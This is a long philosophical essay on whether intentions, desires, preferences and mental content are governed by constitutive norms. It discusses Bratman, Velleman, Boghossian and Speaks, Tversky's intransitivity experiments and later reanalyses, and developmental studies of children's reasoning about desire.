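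Even the weaker principle, that nobody can intend to do something while believing there will be no reason to do it, has a counterexample. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Alfred Mele takes the puzzle to be about intending itself, not only about when it is rational to intend. He imagines Ted, who is under a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across. Ted can choose only whether he drinks it intentionally, and his intentions persist unless he finds a reason to revoke them. He can win the million by forming the intention tonight, because he will drink the toxin anyway and so will have no reason to revoke the intention tomorrow. He will have no reason to drink the toxin, either. Mele thinks the rest of us fail because we are sure we won't even try to drink it. Rudy-Hiller traces this to our certainty that we will have no *motive* that could explain drinking it on purpose. A motive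 needn't be a good reason, so on his account people can intend to do things they know are foolish.

Neither explanation needs a norm. If I am certain that I won't try to drink the toxin, I can't intend to drink it, whatever the concept of intention includes. Similarly, perhaps nobody can believe something for comfort while trying to find out whether it is true.

Weakness of will also makes the comparison with belief less exact. A smoker may conclude that he ought to quit and still decide to go on smoking, but nobody can conclude that a colleague is lying and decide to believe that she isn't. Shah can answer that the smoker has settled what he *ought* to do but not what to do, and that his intention follows his answer to the second question. But it is then hard to see how deciding to smoke differs from forming the intention to smoke. If they are the same, the question whether to intend to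 smoke trivially gives way to the question whether to smoke, and there is nothing left for a norm on intention to explain.

### Intentions as beliefs

Setiya and Velleman try to explain the demands on intention by the demands on belief. Someone who says "I am going to write to my sister tonight" expresses an intention and also makes a prediction. Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". If intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, inconsistent intentions involve inconsistent beliefs. Someone who intends to be in Leeds and in York at noon would believe that he will be in Leeds then, believe that he will be in York then, and know that he can't be in both.

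Means-end coherence takes another step. On Setiya's version:

1. Anna intends to go to Lisbon, so she believes that she will go.
2. She believes that she will go only if she books.
3. She doesn't intend to book, and so doesn't believe that she will.
4. She has therefore failed to draw an obvious conclusion from what she believes, on a matter she has reason to think about.

This would explain why the demands are strict and don't depend on whether Anna's holiday is a good idea. Velleman went further and argued that practical reasoning is a kind of reasoning about what is true. In his early work he described an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation, which comes true because people want to know what they are doing and so act as they expect to.

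Davidson's copier seems to intend to do something without believing that he will. So does someone who intends to post the bills on the way to work but knows how forgetful she is. Velleman replies that such people intend only to try. But if the tenth sheet is blank, the copier surely hasn't done everything he intended. Setiya suggests that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act. This seems true of the copier, but it weakens the derivation, because a person can be fairly confident of each of several things without being confident that all of them are true.

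Bratman also objects that Anna could correct her beliefs without correcting her intentions. If she sincerely but wrongly thinks that she intends to book, and so expects to do it, her beliefs fit together. But she still doesn't intend the means to her end, and she will miss the trip. Bratman also argues that the desire for self-knowledge Velleman appeals to would motivate too much. If I expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word, the same desire should move me to do it.

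Another problem is that Anna may have no particular evidence that she will go to Lisbon before she decides to go, and her decision doesn't rest on any. Grice remarked that if deciding were a way of coming to believe something, it would be "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman answers that she is entitled to form the belief because she knows that forming it will make it true and provide the evidence. But if believing that he could leap a chasm would make a hiker able to do it, that doesn't seem to entitle him to the belief. Setiya thinks Anna is exempt from the usual need for evidence because she knows *how* to do what she intends.

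Even if these replies succeed, the normativist gains less than one might expect, because intention would have no norm of its own. Anna's incoherence would be as bad as failing to draw a conclusion about something that interests her, and Papineau would ask why that is always bad.

### When plans don't work

An anti-normativist can keep nearly everything Bratman says about plans. Intentions help settle matters early so that people can act together and over time, and diaries have a similar function. A diary won't serve its purpose if it lists two meetings for the same hour, or a conference in Oslo but no travel arrangements. Nobody would conclude that diaries are essentially subject to norms, except in Jarvis's modest sense that a broken mousetrap falls short of what mousetraps are for. On this reading, Bratman's demands describe how intentions work when they function properly, and an incoherent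 plan is a malfunction. Bratman himself often writes about the "roles" of intentions and the "normal functioning" of planners, although he thinks norms are involved too.

This reading also explains why people can't be incoherent all the time. If a man has said for ten years that he intends to learn Greek, knows that he would need lessons or a book, and has never looked for either, we stop believing that he intends to learn it. He only wishes to learn it, or likes saying that he will, so he hasn't been breaking a rule of intending.

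The obvious objection is that malfunctions happen *to* people, while incoherence looks like something they do. If a friend tells Anna that it is Thursday night and she hasn't booked, Anna will probably either book or give up the idea, whereas a heart doesn't respond to being told that it has skipped a beat. The anti-normativist can accept this contrast and explain it by what Anna wants. She books because she wants to go, or drops the plan because she finds that she no longer does. On this view, her friend has reminded her of a fact about Friday rather than a duty to be coherent.

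A normativist might answer that Anna recognizes a mistake whichever way she responds, and that this recognition is part of having a plan of one's own. The demands would then be constitutive in Boghossian's sense, in which understanding the state requires understanding the norm. But if the nature of planning can generate one norm of practical reason, it is difficult to say why it would not generate others. Setiya (2014), in *Intention, Plans, and Ethical Rationalism*, argues that explaining means-end coherence by the planning theory leads to a comprehensive ethical rationalism, roughly the view that ethical standards follow from what it is to be a rational agent. He objects to that result and looks for a way to avoid it. Some philosophers would welcome ethical rationalism, but it is a large commitment to accept in order to explain the mistake in Anna's holiday plans.

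## Whether desires and preferences have constitutive norms

Someone who intends to spend Saturday by the sea and also intends to spend it in the library has made a mistake, but someone who merely wants to do both has not. People often want incompatible things, and we don't think they ought to stop. Desire therefore looks the least likely of the attitudes discussed so far to have a norm of its own.

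### Ebenezer and the election

In another of Boghossian's examples, Ebenezer wants Al Gore to be the next US president. His desire has a satisfaction condition, namely that Gore becomes the next president. If Gore loses, Ebenezer is disappointed but not wrong, as he would have been if he had *believed* that Gore would win. Boghossian concludes that a desire's satisfaction condition doesn't by itself yield a correctness condition or an "ought" of any kind.

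He considers one way the desire might be mistaken. Ebenezer may want Gore to win only because he thinks Gore will lower his taxes. If Gore has no such plan, the mistake is in Ebenezer's belief about taxes, not in his desire. If he wanted a Gore presidency for its own sake, there would be no such belief to correct.

### Mud and radios

The main alternative is that wanting something involves seeing it as good. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, trace this view back at least to Aristotle. They contrast it with the view, which they think most philosophers since Hume have taken for granted, that to want something is simply to be inclined to bring it about. On the older view, desire aims at the good as belief aims at the truth, and this suggests a correctness condition:

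A desire is correct only if what it is a desire for is good.

Anscombe defended a version of the older view in *Intention*. She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything. We would try to find out what he sees in it, such as a symbol of something or the pleasure of having something to call his own. If he answers that he sees nothing in it, and that philosophers have shown that people can want anything at all, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense. Bond (2009), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her conclusion that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". Anscombe adds that the good he has in mind must really be a form of good, though he may be wrong to think that the thing has it, so a man who wants mud because he thinks it will cure his rash makes sense even if it won't.

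This shows that we can't understand someone's wanting a thing unless something about it appeals to him, but not that he must judge the thing to be good. "I like the way it squelches" would satisfy most people who asked why he wanted the mud, and that answer describes what he likes.

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds turned off. He doesn't do it to hear anything, and nothing about turning on radios attracts him. Quinn thought this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio. If wanting were only being disposed to act, the man would want the radios on in the same sense that a thirsty person wants water, but he seems more like somebody with a tic.

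So something seems to be missing, but the example doesn't settle what it is. It might be the thought that it is good for radios to be on, or a feeling, such as pleasure in the noise or unease at a silent radio. If we add the unease, the man becomes a familiar sort of person with an odd compulsion, and he may still think there is nothing good about a room full of radios. Someone who holds the motivational view can also say that the man does want the radios on, and that Quinn has shown only that some desires are not reasons.

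### Wanting what is bad

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he sees some value in it. He wants a theory with room for people who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, describes someone who makes a cutting remark because it will hurt, and who admits that this makes the remark thoroughly bad. Augustine confessed that as a boy he stole pears and threw them away, because he enjoyed doing wrong.

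The older view can explain Augustine's case more easily, since enjoyment is a good, even if theft is a bad way to get it. The person who makes the cutting remark may similarly see some good in having power over the victim or in getting even. Raz (2016) argues in *The Guise of the Bad* that acting under the guise of the bad, so far as it is possible at all, doesn't contradict the thesis that people act under the guise of the good. But if feeling drawn to something is enough for seeing it as good, then people always see what they want as good only because "seeing it as good" means little more than wanting it.

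Velleman also examines why philosophers came to hold the view. A man looks at his watch because he wants to know the time and believes that looking will tell him. We say that he looked for a reason, which suggests that something he had in mind counted in favour of looking. But the contents of his desire and belief are just that he knows the time and that looking will tell him, and neither favours looking. Someone who dreaded knowing the time could have the same two contents in mind and leave his watch alone. To remove the discrepancy, some philosophers include the man's approval in what he thinks. The thought that it would be *good* to know the time, together with his belief, implies that it would be good, at least in one way, to look.

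Velleman takes Davidson to be the leading defender of this move. In Davidson's example, a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve its taste, and the natural expression of his desire is "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew".

Velleman objects that a young child wants things long before it has the concept of being worth wanting. He asks how anybody could teach a child that concept except by disciplining desires it already has. Davidson's wording seems to avoid this objection, because the cook doesn't have to think the sentence that would express his desire. But then what justifies adding the sage need not be in the cook's mind at all, and his desire no longer guides him the way a reason does.

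A subtler version of the view that we desire things as good doesn't require a separate thought about goodness. To believe that it is raining is to regard this as true, without a further belief that "it is raining" is true, which would need another belief behind it, and so on. Similarly, perhaps to want to know the time is to regard it as good that one knows the time. Velleman replies that desire does involve regarding something as *to be brought about*, but that calling this "good" doesn't turn it into a judgement of value. The comparison with belief supports him, because someone who assumes something for the sake of argument also regards it as true, yet a false assumption isn't incorrect in the way a false belief is. So the way an attitude presents its content doesn't settle which standard applies to it.

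Other defenders treat desires as appearances of goodness. Two equal lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them, and a cigarette can look good to a smoker who knows that it isn't. This view accounts well for the desires of small children, who can see things without having concepts for everything they see, and of people who want what they think is worthless. It also gives desires a standard, since an appearance can be accurate or misleading. But we judge a surveyor's measurement of a church tower by the same standard, and someone to whom the equal lines look unequal hasn't done anything she ought not to do.

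### Where the "ought" would come from

Boghossian doesn't rule out norms on desire. He accepts that if there are facts about what is objectively desirable, one could say that Ebenezer's desire that Gore be president is correct only if a Gore presidency is desirable. But he thinks any resulting "ought" would come from those facts about value, not from the desire's having content.

This reply is too quick on its own, because whether a belief complies with the truth norm also depends on facts outside the attitude. Events on a mountain, for example, determine whether Ebenezer's belief about Mallory complies. A normativist could say that facts about value determine which desires are correct, and that the nature of desire makes that standard apply to them.

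Boghossian's own test counts against the view that desires have constitutive norms. Suppose Marco thinks there are no facts about value, only things that people like. He can still understand that Ebenezer wants Gore to win, and predict that Ebenezer will vote for Gore and sulk if he loses. It is much harder to imagine Marco understanding what Ebenezer *believes* about the election if Marco thinks there is no such thing as being right about the result.

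Desire also lacks transparency, the feature on which Shah and Velleman based their case for the truth norm. Once Sullivan-Bissett has concluded that her partner is unfaithful, she can't help believing it. A smoker who wonders whether to want a cigarette may well ask whether it would do him any good, but he can conclude that it wouldn't and go on wanting it. So even if desires are in some sense supposed to be for good things, thinking about what is good doesn't settle what a person wants, and there is no transparency for a norm to explain.

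### Three bicycles

Preferences seem more promising for the normativist, because they have to fit together. Most theories of rational choice assume that they are transitive:

If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.

As a norm with wide scope, this becomes:

You ought not to (prefer A to B, prefer B to C, and prefer C to A).

Like the norm of consistency for intentions, the norm against cyclic preferences leaves open which preference to give up. The usual argument for it is the money pump. Suppose Clara prefers a green bicycle to a red one, a blue one to the green one, and the red one to the blue one. She owns the red bicycle and has £100, and a dealer offers her swaps at £5 each.

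1. She prefers green to red, so she pays £5 for the green bicycle and has £95 left.
2. She prefers blue to green, so she pays £5 for the blue one and has £90 left.
3. She prefers red to blue, so she pays £5 for the red one and has £85 left.

She is back where she started, but £15 poorer. After six rounds she has the red bicycle and £10.

This is a good reason for Clara to sort out her preferences, but it is a reason of the umbrella kind. It depends on her caring about money and meeting a dealer who offers the right swaps. She could also protect herself by refusing to buy back anything she has sold. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky 1969) mentions a drawback that doesn't involve a dealer. If an employer with intransitive preferences chooses a candidate by comparing them two at a time, the order of the comparisons decides who gets the job. That is undesirable too, but only for people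 who have to make such choices and care how they come out.

Davidson thought that transitivity is partly constitutive of preference, as it is of length. Suppose a surveyor's apprentice reports that one pole is longer than a second, the second is longer than a third, and the third is longer than the first. We would conclude that he had made a mistake or hadn't been comparing their lengths. Davidson held that it is similarly unclear what could convince us that someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, all at the same time.

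Preferences, like lengths, can be represented on a numerical scale only if they are transitive. If we can give each option a number so that a person always prefers the option with the higher number, her preferences must be transitive, because the ordering of numbers is. Similarly, we could not measure lengths in metres if A could be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A.

But the comparison is awkward for a normativist. Transitivity is constitutive of length, yet nobody thinks that poles ought to have transitive lengths. If preference is like length, then Clara's pattern is impossible rather than forbidden. Davidson would say that the principle for preference, unlike the one for length, is a principle of rationality. Even so, as with the flock of birds, a condition that attitudes must meet in order to exist may not be an instruction to anybody.

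### Five gambles

Davidson also tested transitivity experimentally, and Tversky lists his 1959 study with Jacob Marschak among several that found no significant violation. Tversky thought that such studies had failed to find violations because the experimenters didn't know where to look, and he designed his own study around a particular rule for choosing.

Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests aren't perfectly reliable. If two candidates' scores differ by more than three points, she chooses the one with the higher score. Otherwise, she chooses the more experienced one. Alice has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Ben has 122 and four years, and Carol has 124 and two years. The employer prefers Alice to Ben and Ben to Carol, because the scores in each pair are close enough that experience decides. But Carol scores four points higher than Alice, so the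 employer prefers Carol to Alice. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, even though her rule is sensible.

In Tversky's first experiment, the options were five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in black between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better chance. He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who tended to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles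 mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of the preliminary session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight students violated transitivity, five of them to a statistically significant degree. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another explained that he chose the higher prize when the difference in chances was small, and the better chance when it was big. When asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he said he didn't think so, but wasn't sure.

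The effect depended on how far apart the gambles' chances and prizes were. Of another 36 students, 13 showed the cyclical pattern in a short test with the original gambles. Only six did so when Tversky spread the chances further apart, and eight when he moved the prizes closer together.

In the second experiment, 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again kept only the students who seemed to follow his rule, in this case 15, and gave each a set of five applicants spaced to suit the student's own threshold. About 31% of the possible triples of applicants were intransitive. Tversky estimated that 20% would have been intransitive if the students' underlying preferences had been transitive, and 30% if they had been following his rule.

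None of these students had noticed the cycles in their choices. When one of them saw his own, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the rule to him, the student called it a reasonable way to make choices and said he had probably used it before.

### The adviser's meetings

These results don't show that anyone had cyclical preferences at any one time. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis didn't allow participants to have different true orders of preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to his measure itself.

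The adviser always chooses the place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she prefers the alumni centre, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over many weeks, she therefore chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. By Tversky's measure her preferences form a cycle, although they are transitive on each day.

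Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person's choices could have come from a mixture of transitive rankings that change over time. For this to be possible, the proportions have to obey a rule:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, she must do both at least 80% of the time. Whenever she does both, she ranks A above C, so she must rank A above C at least 80% of the time. The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. A second adviser, who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 70% of the time, fails, since the total is 1.1. By Tversky's measure, the second adviser's preferences count as transitive, because each figure is above half.

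When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's first experiment, six of the eight students had proportions that broke the rule somewhere. Only one did so by a statistically significant margin, and another was borderline. The first student's violations could easily have arisen by chance. The team also reanalysed 107 datasets from studies that compared different people's choices and found four significant violations, about as many as expected by chance.

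They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected in advance. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets. One set was Tversky's, with the prizes raised to match 2007 prices. In another, all the gambles had average winnings of $8.80, and in the third the prizes were things like paperbacks and film rentals. Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, 23 obeyed the rule perfectly and only two broke it significantly.

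This is strong evidence that people rarely have stable cycles, even with options that researchers chose to produce them, but weaker evidence that nobody does. Regenwetter and colleagues treat the two significant violations as probably due to chance, but both came from the same student, and chance violations would more likely have come from two different students. They estimated that their test would detect 77% of simulated alternatives, but they generated these at random, not from Tversky's rule.

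Choices that could have come from changing rankings may also have come from something else. The choices of the student who described his method to Tversky pass the new test, but he described a single method that produces cycles, not a series of changes of mind. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data, and they prefer their own explanation because it is simpler.

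### If someone really went round in a circle

Suppose further tests confirmed that, on one afternoon and without changing his mind, the student with both violations chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, and then e over a. How we should describe him depends on what preferences are.

On Davidson's view, someone whose choices among five gambles form a cycle has no settled preference among them, and an observer should look for a better description of what he is choosing. Perhaps he sees gamble a offered with gamble e as a different option from gamble a offered with gamble b, because only the first would make him feel reckless. The cycle then disappears, because he isn't choosing between the same things each time. Redescribing options is often sensible, since someone may well like red bicycles only when they are next to blue ones. But an observer can always divide options in this way,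 and if there is no limit on doing so, no pattern of choices could ever count as a cycle. Davidson's claim would then fit any choices people made, and so would tell us nothing about them.

If there is a limit, the student seems to have preferences after all. He makes the same choice between any two of the gambles every week, he can say why, and he would presumably pay to swap one for the other. But he has no ranking of all five. We could define "preference" so that it requires a ranking, as "longer than" does, but then we would need another word for the states that explain what he does.

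For a normativist, someone with cyclic preferences has real preferences, but they are defective in the way contradictory beliefs are. Tversky provides some support for this. The vast majority of his participants said that people's preferences are transitive and should be, and he cites evidence that people who discover cycles in their own preferences tend to correct them. This shows that people accept transitivity as a norm, but not that having preferences depends on that norm.

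If preferring one thing to another means judging it better, we can explain why the student is wrong. If "better than" is transitive, as most people assume, his judgements can't all be true. But the norm he breaks would then be a norm on belief, as in Setiya's account of intention, and preference would have no norm of its own. If preferring isn't judging, the normativist has to explain what is wrong with cyclic preferences when no dealer is there to exploit them.

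An anti-normativist can say that the student's preferences are merely unusual. Tversky himself doubted that such choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing complicated options feature by feature saves effort, and usually comes close to what a person would choose after considering everything. It goes wrong mainly when someone has arranged the options to exploit it. His example is a customer who sets out to buy a car for $2,089 and agrees to one small extra after another until the price is $2,593. The customer may then prefer the plain car to the one he has built up. The $504 difference gives him a good reason to think again, but the student with the gambles may have no such reason.

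The reanalysis also covered a 2001 study of gray jays, which hoard food. Four of the 12 birds significantly violated the rule for transitive preferences, a far higher proportion than in any of the human experiments. The violations may not be cycles, since the test also assumes that a bird is never indifferent between two options. If they are, it would be strange to say that the jays ought to have chosen otherwise. Davidson, who doubted that creatures without language have thoughts, could say that jays have no preferences. But most people who watched a jay take one piece of food and leave another would say that it preferred the one it took.

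## Whether norms on belief carry over to content itself

The case for a constitutive norm is much stronger for belief than for desire. This is awkward for content normativism, because people can take different attitudes to the same content. Suppose a woman on a bus idly imagines that she has missed her stop. She doesn't believe it or want it, and she makes no mistake if her stop is still ahead. As Boghossian says of thoughts that people merely entertain, "you can do what you want with them." A minute later she sees an unfamiliar street and comes to believe that she has missed her stop. The content is the same, but now she is wrong if the stop is still ahead. If the norm came with the content, it should have applied when she was only imagining.

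### Daydreams in South Bend

Speaks (2009), in *The Normativity of Content and 'the Frege Point'*, turns this difficulty into a test. He borrows it from Peter Geach, who was arguing against the view that calling something good simply *is* commending it. In "if the film is good, we'll stay to the end", "good" has its usual meaning, but the speaker isn't commending the film. So commending is something people do with the word, not part of its meaning. In the same way, Speaks argues, if norms belonged to contents, they would govern every attitude with a content. Brandom accepts this consequence, since he holds that any state with a content must be open to assessment as correct or successful.

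Speaks's counterexample is daydreaming. In South Bend, Indiana, he often daydreams that it is warm and sunny and there is no snow on the ground. No weather would make this the correct daydream to have. Perhaps he ought not to daydream while a visiting speaker is giving a talk, but that applies whatever the daydream's content.

A normativist could reply that daydreams have a different kind of content from beliefs. But Speaks says that as a boy he daydreamed that he would one day write a paper about the normativity of content, and that he now believes he has written one. It is hard to understand how his daydream came true unless he now believes what he once daydreamed.

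The normativist could also point out that the norm on belief is sensitive to content, since believing that grass is green is correct under different conditions from believing that it is red. Speaks compares this with stealing. It may be permissible to steal bread for a starving family, or a car to catch a dangerous criminal, so whether a theft is wrong can depend on what the thief takes, but nobody concludes from this that bread and cars are normative. Speaks grants for the sake of argument that people ought not to have false beliefs, but he thinks the nature of belief explains this completely.

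This argument is strong against content-engendered norms but much weaker against the view that norms determine content. Hlobil's comparison with money helps explain why, since a banknote is still money while it lies in a drawer. Similarly, rules about what to believe might determine which thoughts are about snow, even if people who daydream about snow are not subject to those rules. Speaks allows for such theories and objects only to defending them on the ground that content is plainly normative and that a theory of content has to explain why.

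### The creature that only wants

Boghossian recognized the problem of shared contents and suggested a way round it. Content would still be normative if people could understand it only through its role in belief. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand that someone believes something, you must understand that she ought to believe it only if it is true.
2. Contents are whatever attitudes are directed at, so you can understand what a content is only by understanding attitudes.
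3. You can understand the other attitudes only by understanding belief.
4. So you can understand content only through belief, and therefore only through an "ought".

To support the third step, Boghossian tries to imagine two creatures. One has beliefs but no desires, which he finds strange but not incoherent. The other has desires but no beliefs. It wants the apple in front of it, say, without believing an apple is there, and Boghossian can make no sense of this. He concludes that someone could have the concept of belief without the concept of desire, but not the other way round.

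He explains the difference by the principle that you can want something to be so only if you believe it isn't so or are unsure whether it is. If I know that it is snowing, I can be glad about it, but I can't want it to snow. An apparent counterexample is Lars, who says he lives in Aarhus because he wants to live there. Boghossian answers that Lars is only expressing satisfaction with his choice and an inclination to stick to it. Being glad, sad or angry that Clinton won the election also presupposes believing that he won.

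Boghossian adds that naturalists have the most reason to accept that belief comes first. On theories like those of Dretske and Jerry Fodor, a mental symbol means that it is raining if, under ideal conditions, the symbol would be in the thinker's "belief box" when and only when it was raining. Desire couldn't determine meaning in this way, because there are no conditions under which people want only what is already the case.

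This gives the argument less support than it seems to. The theories explain what makes a symbol mean something, not what a person must grasp to have the idea of content. A naturalist can also describe the belief box by what puts symbols into it and what they then cause. So a naturalist can agree that content depends on belief while denying, as Papineau does, that belief depends on an "ought".

### Beer in the fridge

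Miller (2008), in *Thoughts, oughts and the conceptual primacy of belief*, objects that we can only understand belief and desire together. To understand that Ebenezer believes there is beer in the fridge, you have to understand that he will normally go to the fridge if he wants a beer, and to understand that he wants a beer, you have to understand that he will normally go there if he believes it has beer in it. On this view, nobody can think of a creature as having beliefs without thinking of it as at least capable of desires, so Boghossian's pure believer is inconceivable.

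The objection is weaker than Miller thinks. If nobody can understand desire without understanding belief, then anyone who comes to understand content through desire must also understand belief, whether or not understanding belief also requires understanding desire. Kalantari, in *Content Normativity and the Interdependency of Belief and Desire*, argues along these lines that content is still "indirectly" normative, meaning that we can understand it only through something that is itself normative.

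But by this standard desire is indirectly normative too, and so are gladness and anger, if Boghossian is right about them. A getaway car is also normative in this sense, since nobody can understand what one is without the idea of a crime. If meeting this standard is enough, content can be normative even though a person who merely wants or imagines something is not subject to any norm for doing so.

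Boghossian's argument also has to cover merely entertaining a thought, and he admits that this doesn't obviously presuppose belief. He suspects that it might, because entertaining a thought seems to be more than thinking of something without believing or wanting it, but he doesn't say what more. Someone who understands what another person is imagining knows how things would have to be for it to be true. That seems to be enough for the idea of a content, and it doesn't involve anyone's believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Boghossian is committed to saying that people who reject content normativism either don't grasp the concept of content or are using a different one. That is hard to believe of philosophers who have spent years writing about content.

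In 2003 Boghossian left the question open, though he was inclined to think that the priority of belief reflected something deep about content. He is more doubtful in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, a later reply to Gibbard. Like Baker, he thinks that evidence can explain Gibbard's rule for "nothing", and he appeals to the norm that people ought to believe what they have undefeated evidence for. But people can also hope for or want the same contents, and different norms, if any, apply to those attitudes. He therefore now thinks it makes more sense to trace the norms to the attitudes, which is very close to Speaks's view.

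### Crackers and broccoli

If nobody can have the concept of desire without the concept of belief, children shouldn't acquire the concept of desire first. According to Steglich-Petersen and Michael's *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning*, most developmental psychologists think children do acquire it first.

The best-known experiment with very young children is in *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997). It tested 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each child had 45 seconds to taste goldfish-shaped crackers and raw broccoli from two bowls. The experimenter then tasted both. With half the children, she showed delight at the crackers, which the children themselves generally preferred, and disgust at the broccoli. With the other half, she did the reverse. She then put her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can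 you give me some?"

*The Child as Econometrician* gives the share of offers that matched what she had liked:

| | She liked the crackers | She liked the broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 72% | 12.5% |
| 18 months | 75.9% | 69% |

The younger children mostly gave the woman crackers, regardless of which food she had liked. The older ones mostly gave her what she had liked, even when they preferred the other food. Repacholi and Gopnik concluded that 18-month-olds understand that other people's desires can differ from their own. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* points out that the children only had to notice that this woman and broccoli go together. They could do that without understanding that she wants something to be the case, so the experiment doesn't show that they had any idea of content.

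Steglich-Petersen and Michael describe a study of two-year-olds by Wellman and Woolley that comes closer to showing this. The children heard stories about cardboard characters who were looking for something, such as a rabbit. They predicted that a character would keep looking until she found the rabbit, and that she would be happy if she found it and sad if she didn't. When the character wanted something different from what the child wanted, 85% of the children answered correctly on all three trials. When the character wanted the same thing but had a different belief about where it was, only 45% did.

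Some psychologists think children understand belief much earlier than this suggests. In one study, a woman did not see somebody move an object. Fifteen-month-olds looked longer when she searched for it in the right place, as if they had expected her to be mistaken. But the evidence for early understanding has weakened. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated an influential study of where two-year-olds look when somebody with a false belief is about to act. They tested 160 children and found no evidence that the children anticipated the action, although two of the original researchers were on the team. *Actions do not speak louder than words* reports a similar failure with a task in which two-year-olds had to take an adult's false belief into account to help her. These failures concern particular tests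 and don't show that two-year-olds have no grasp of belief.

Boghossian could reply that we need not explain concepts in the order people learn them. Small children talk about their grandmothers long before they know that a grandmother is the mother of a parent, but nobody could explain what a grandmother is without mentioning parents. At first the children have only a partial concept, perhaps of a kind old woman who visits on Sundays. Two-year-olds may likewise have only a partial concept of wanting, because they don't understand that someone who wants a rabbit may look for it in the wrong place.

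This reply is fair, but it leaves a difficulty for Boghossian. His evidence was that he couldn't think of a creature as having wants without also thinking of it as having beliefs. The two-year-olds seem to do something close to that when they take it that the rabbit is where it is and that the girl wants it, without considering what she thinks. Their idea of wanting is crude, but it includes something that may or may not happen and that will please the girl if it does. If that is enough for a basic idea of content, people can acquire the idea without the concept of belief, and the experiments count against step 3. If it isn't, Boghossian has to explain what is missing without assuming that it is belief.

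### The arcane pub

Alan Millar discusses another way to connect norms with content, which starts from what it takes to have a concept. To have the concept *widow* is to be able to use it in one's beliefs, wants and other attitudes. These attitudes have to fit together rationally, so anyone who has the concept is committed to using it in keeping with its content. Someone who knows that Joan's husband is alive but concludes that Joan is a widow has misused the concept.

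A person can misuse a word because she can say it without understanding it. It is less clear that anyone can misuse a concept, because a concept has nothing like a word's sound that a person could have while getting the content wrong. The encyclopedia entry's example of the person who confuses "arcane" with "ancient" was meant to show this.

Tyler Burge's work suggests another description. On his view, people can have a concept that they only partly understand, as long as they use the word for it more or less correctly and intend to use it as their community does. Suppose Dev usually uses "arcane" correctly, of obscure rules and rituals, but thinks it also applies to anything very old. He believes that his village pub is arcane because it dates from 1540. When a friend explains what the word means, Dev accepts that he was wrong about the pub, rather than saying that he was using the word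 in a sense of his own. This suggests that he had the concept *arcane* all along and had misapplied it, so concepts can have proper uses that differ from how a particular thinker uses them.

The encyclopedia entry objects that the example depends on Dev's wanting to use the word as other people do. If he didn't care, he would still have concepts, but there would be no community standard for him to violate. So the "ought" is merely instrumental. It also seems to disappear for the experts whose usage sets the standard.

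Burge's description also makes it harder to see Dev as rational. If Dev thinks that the pub is ancient and just uses the wrong word, his inference from its age is fine. If he thinks that the pub is arcane, as Burge holds, the inference is a bad one. So Burge's cases don't fit easily with the idea, which many normativists about content also accept, that a person's concepts are the ones that make her reasoning rational.

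### Pawns, bread and property

Even if there are rules for using concepts, they may apply only because people use the concepts in beliefs. In *Rules of Belief and the Normativity of Intentional Content*, Green calls this the Source Objection and replies that the rules come from belief and content equally.

Green treats judging, by which he means forming a belief, as an activity like chess. Chess has players, moves and pieces, and nobody can play it unless its rules are in force. A pawn is by nature something players move, and certain moves are by nature moves with a pawn. So if something is a pawn, there is a game of chess with rules in force, such as the rule that pawns capture only diagonally. Judging likewise has thinkers, acts of judging and contents. Every judgement has a content, and something is a content only if somebody could judge it to be true. Green concludes that if someone has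 a concept, the rules for judging with it apply to her because of what a concept is.

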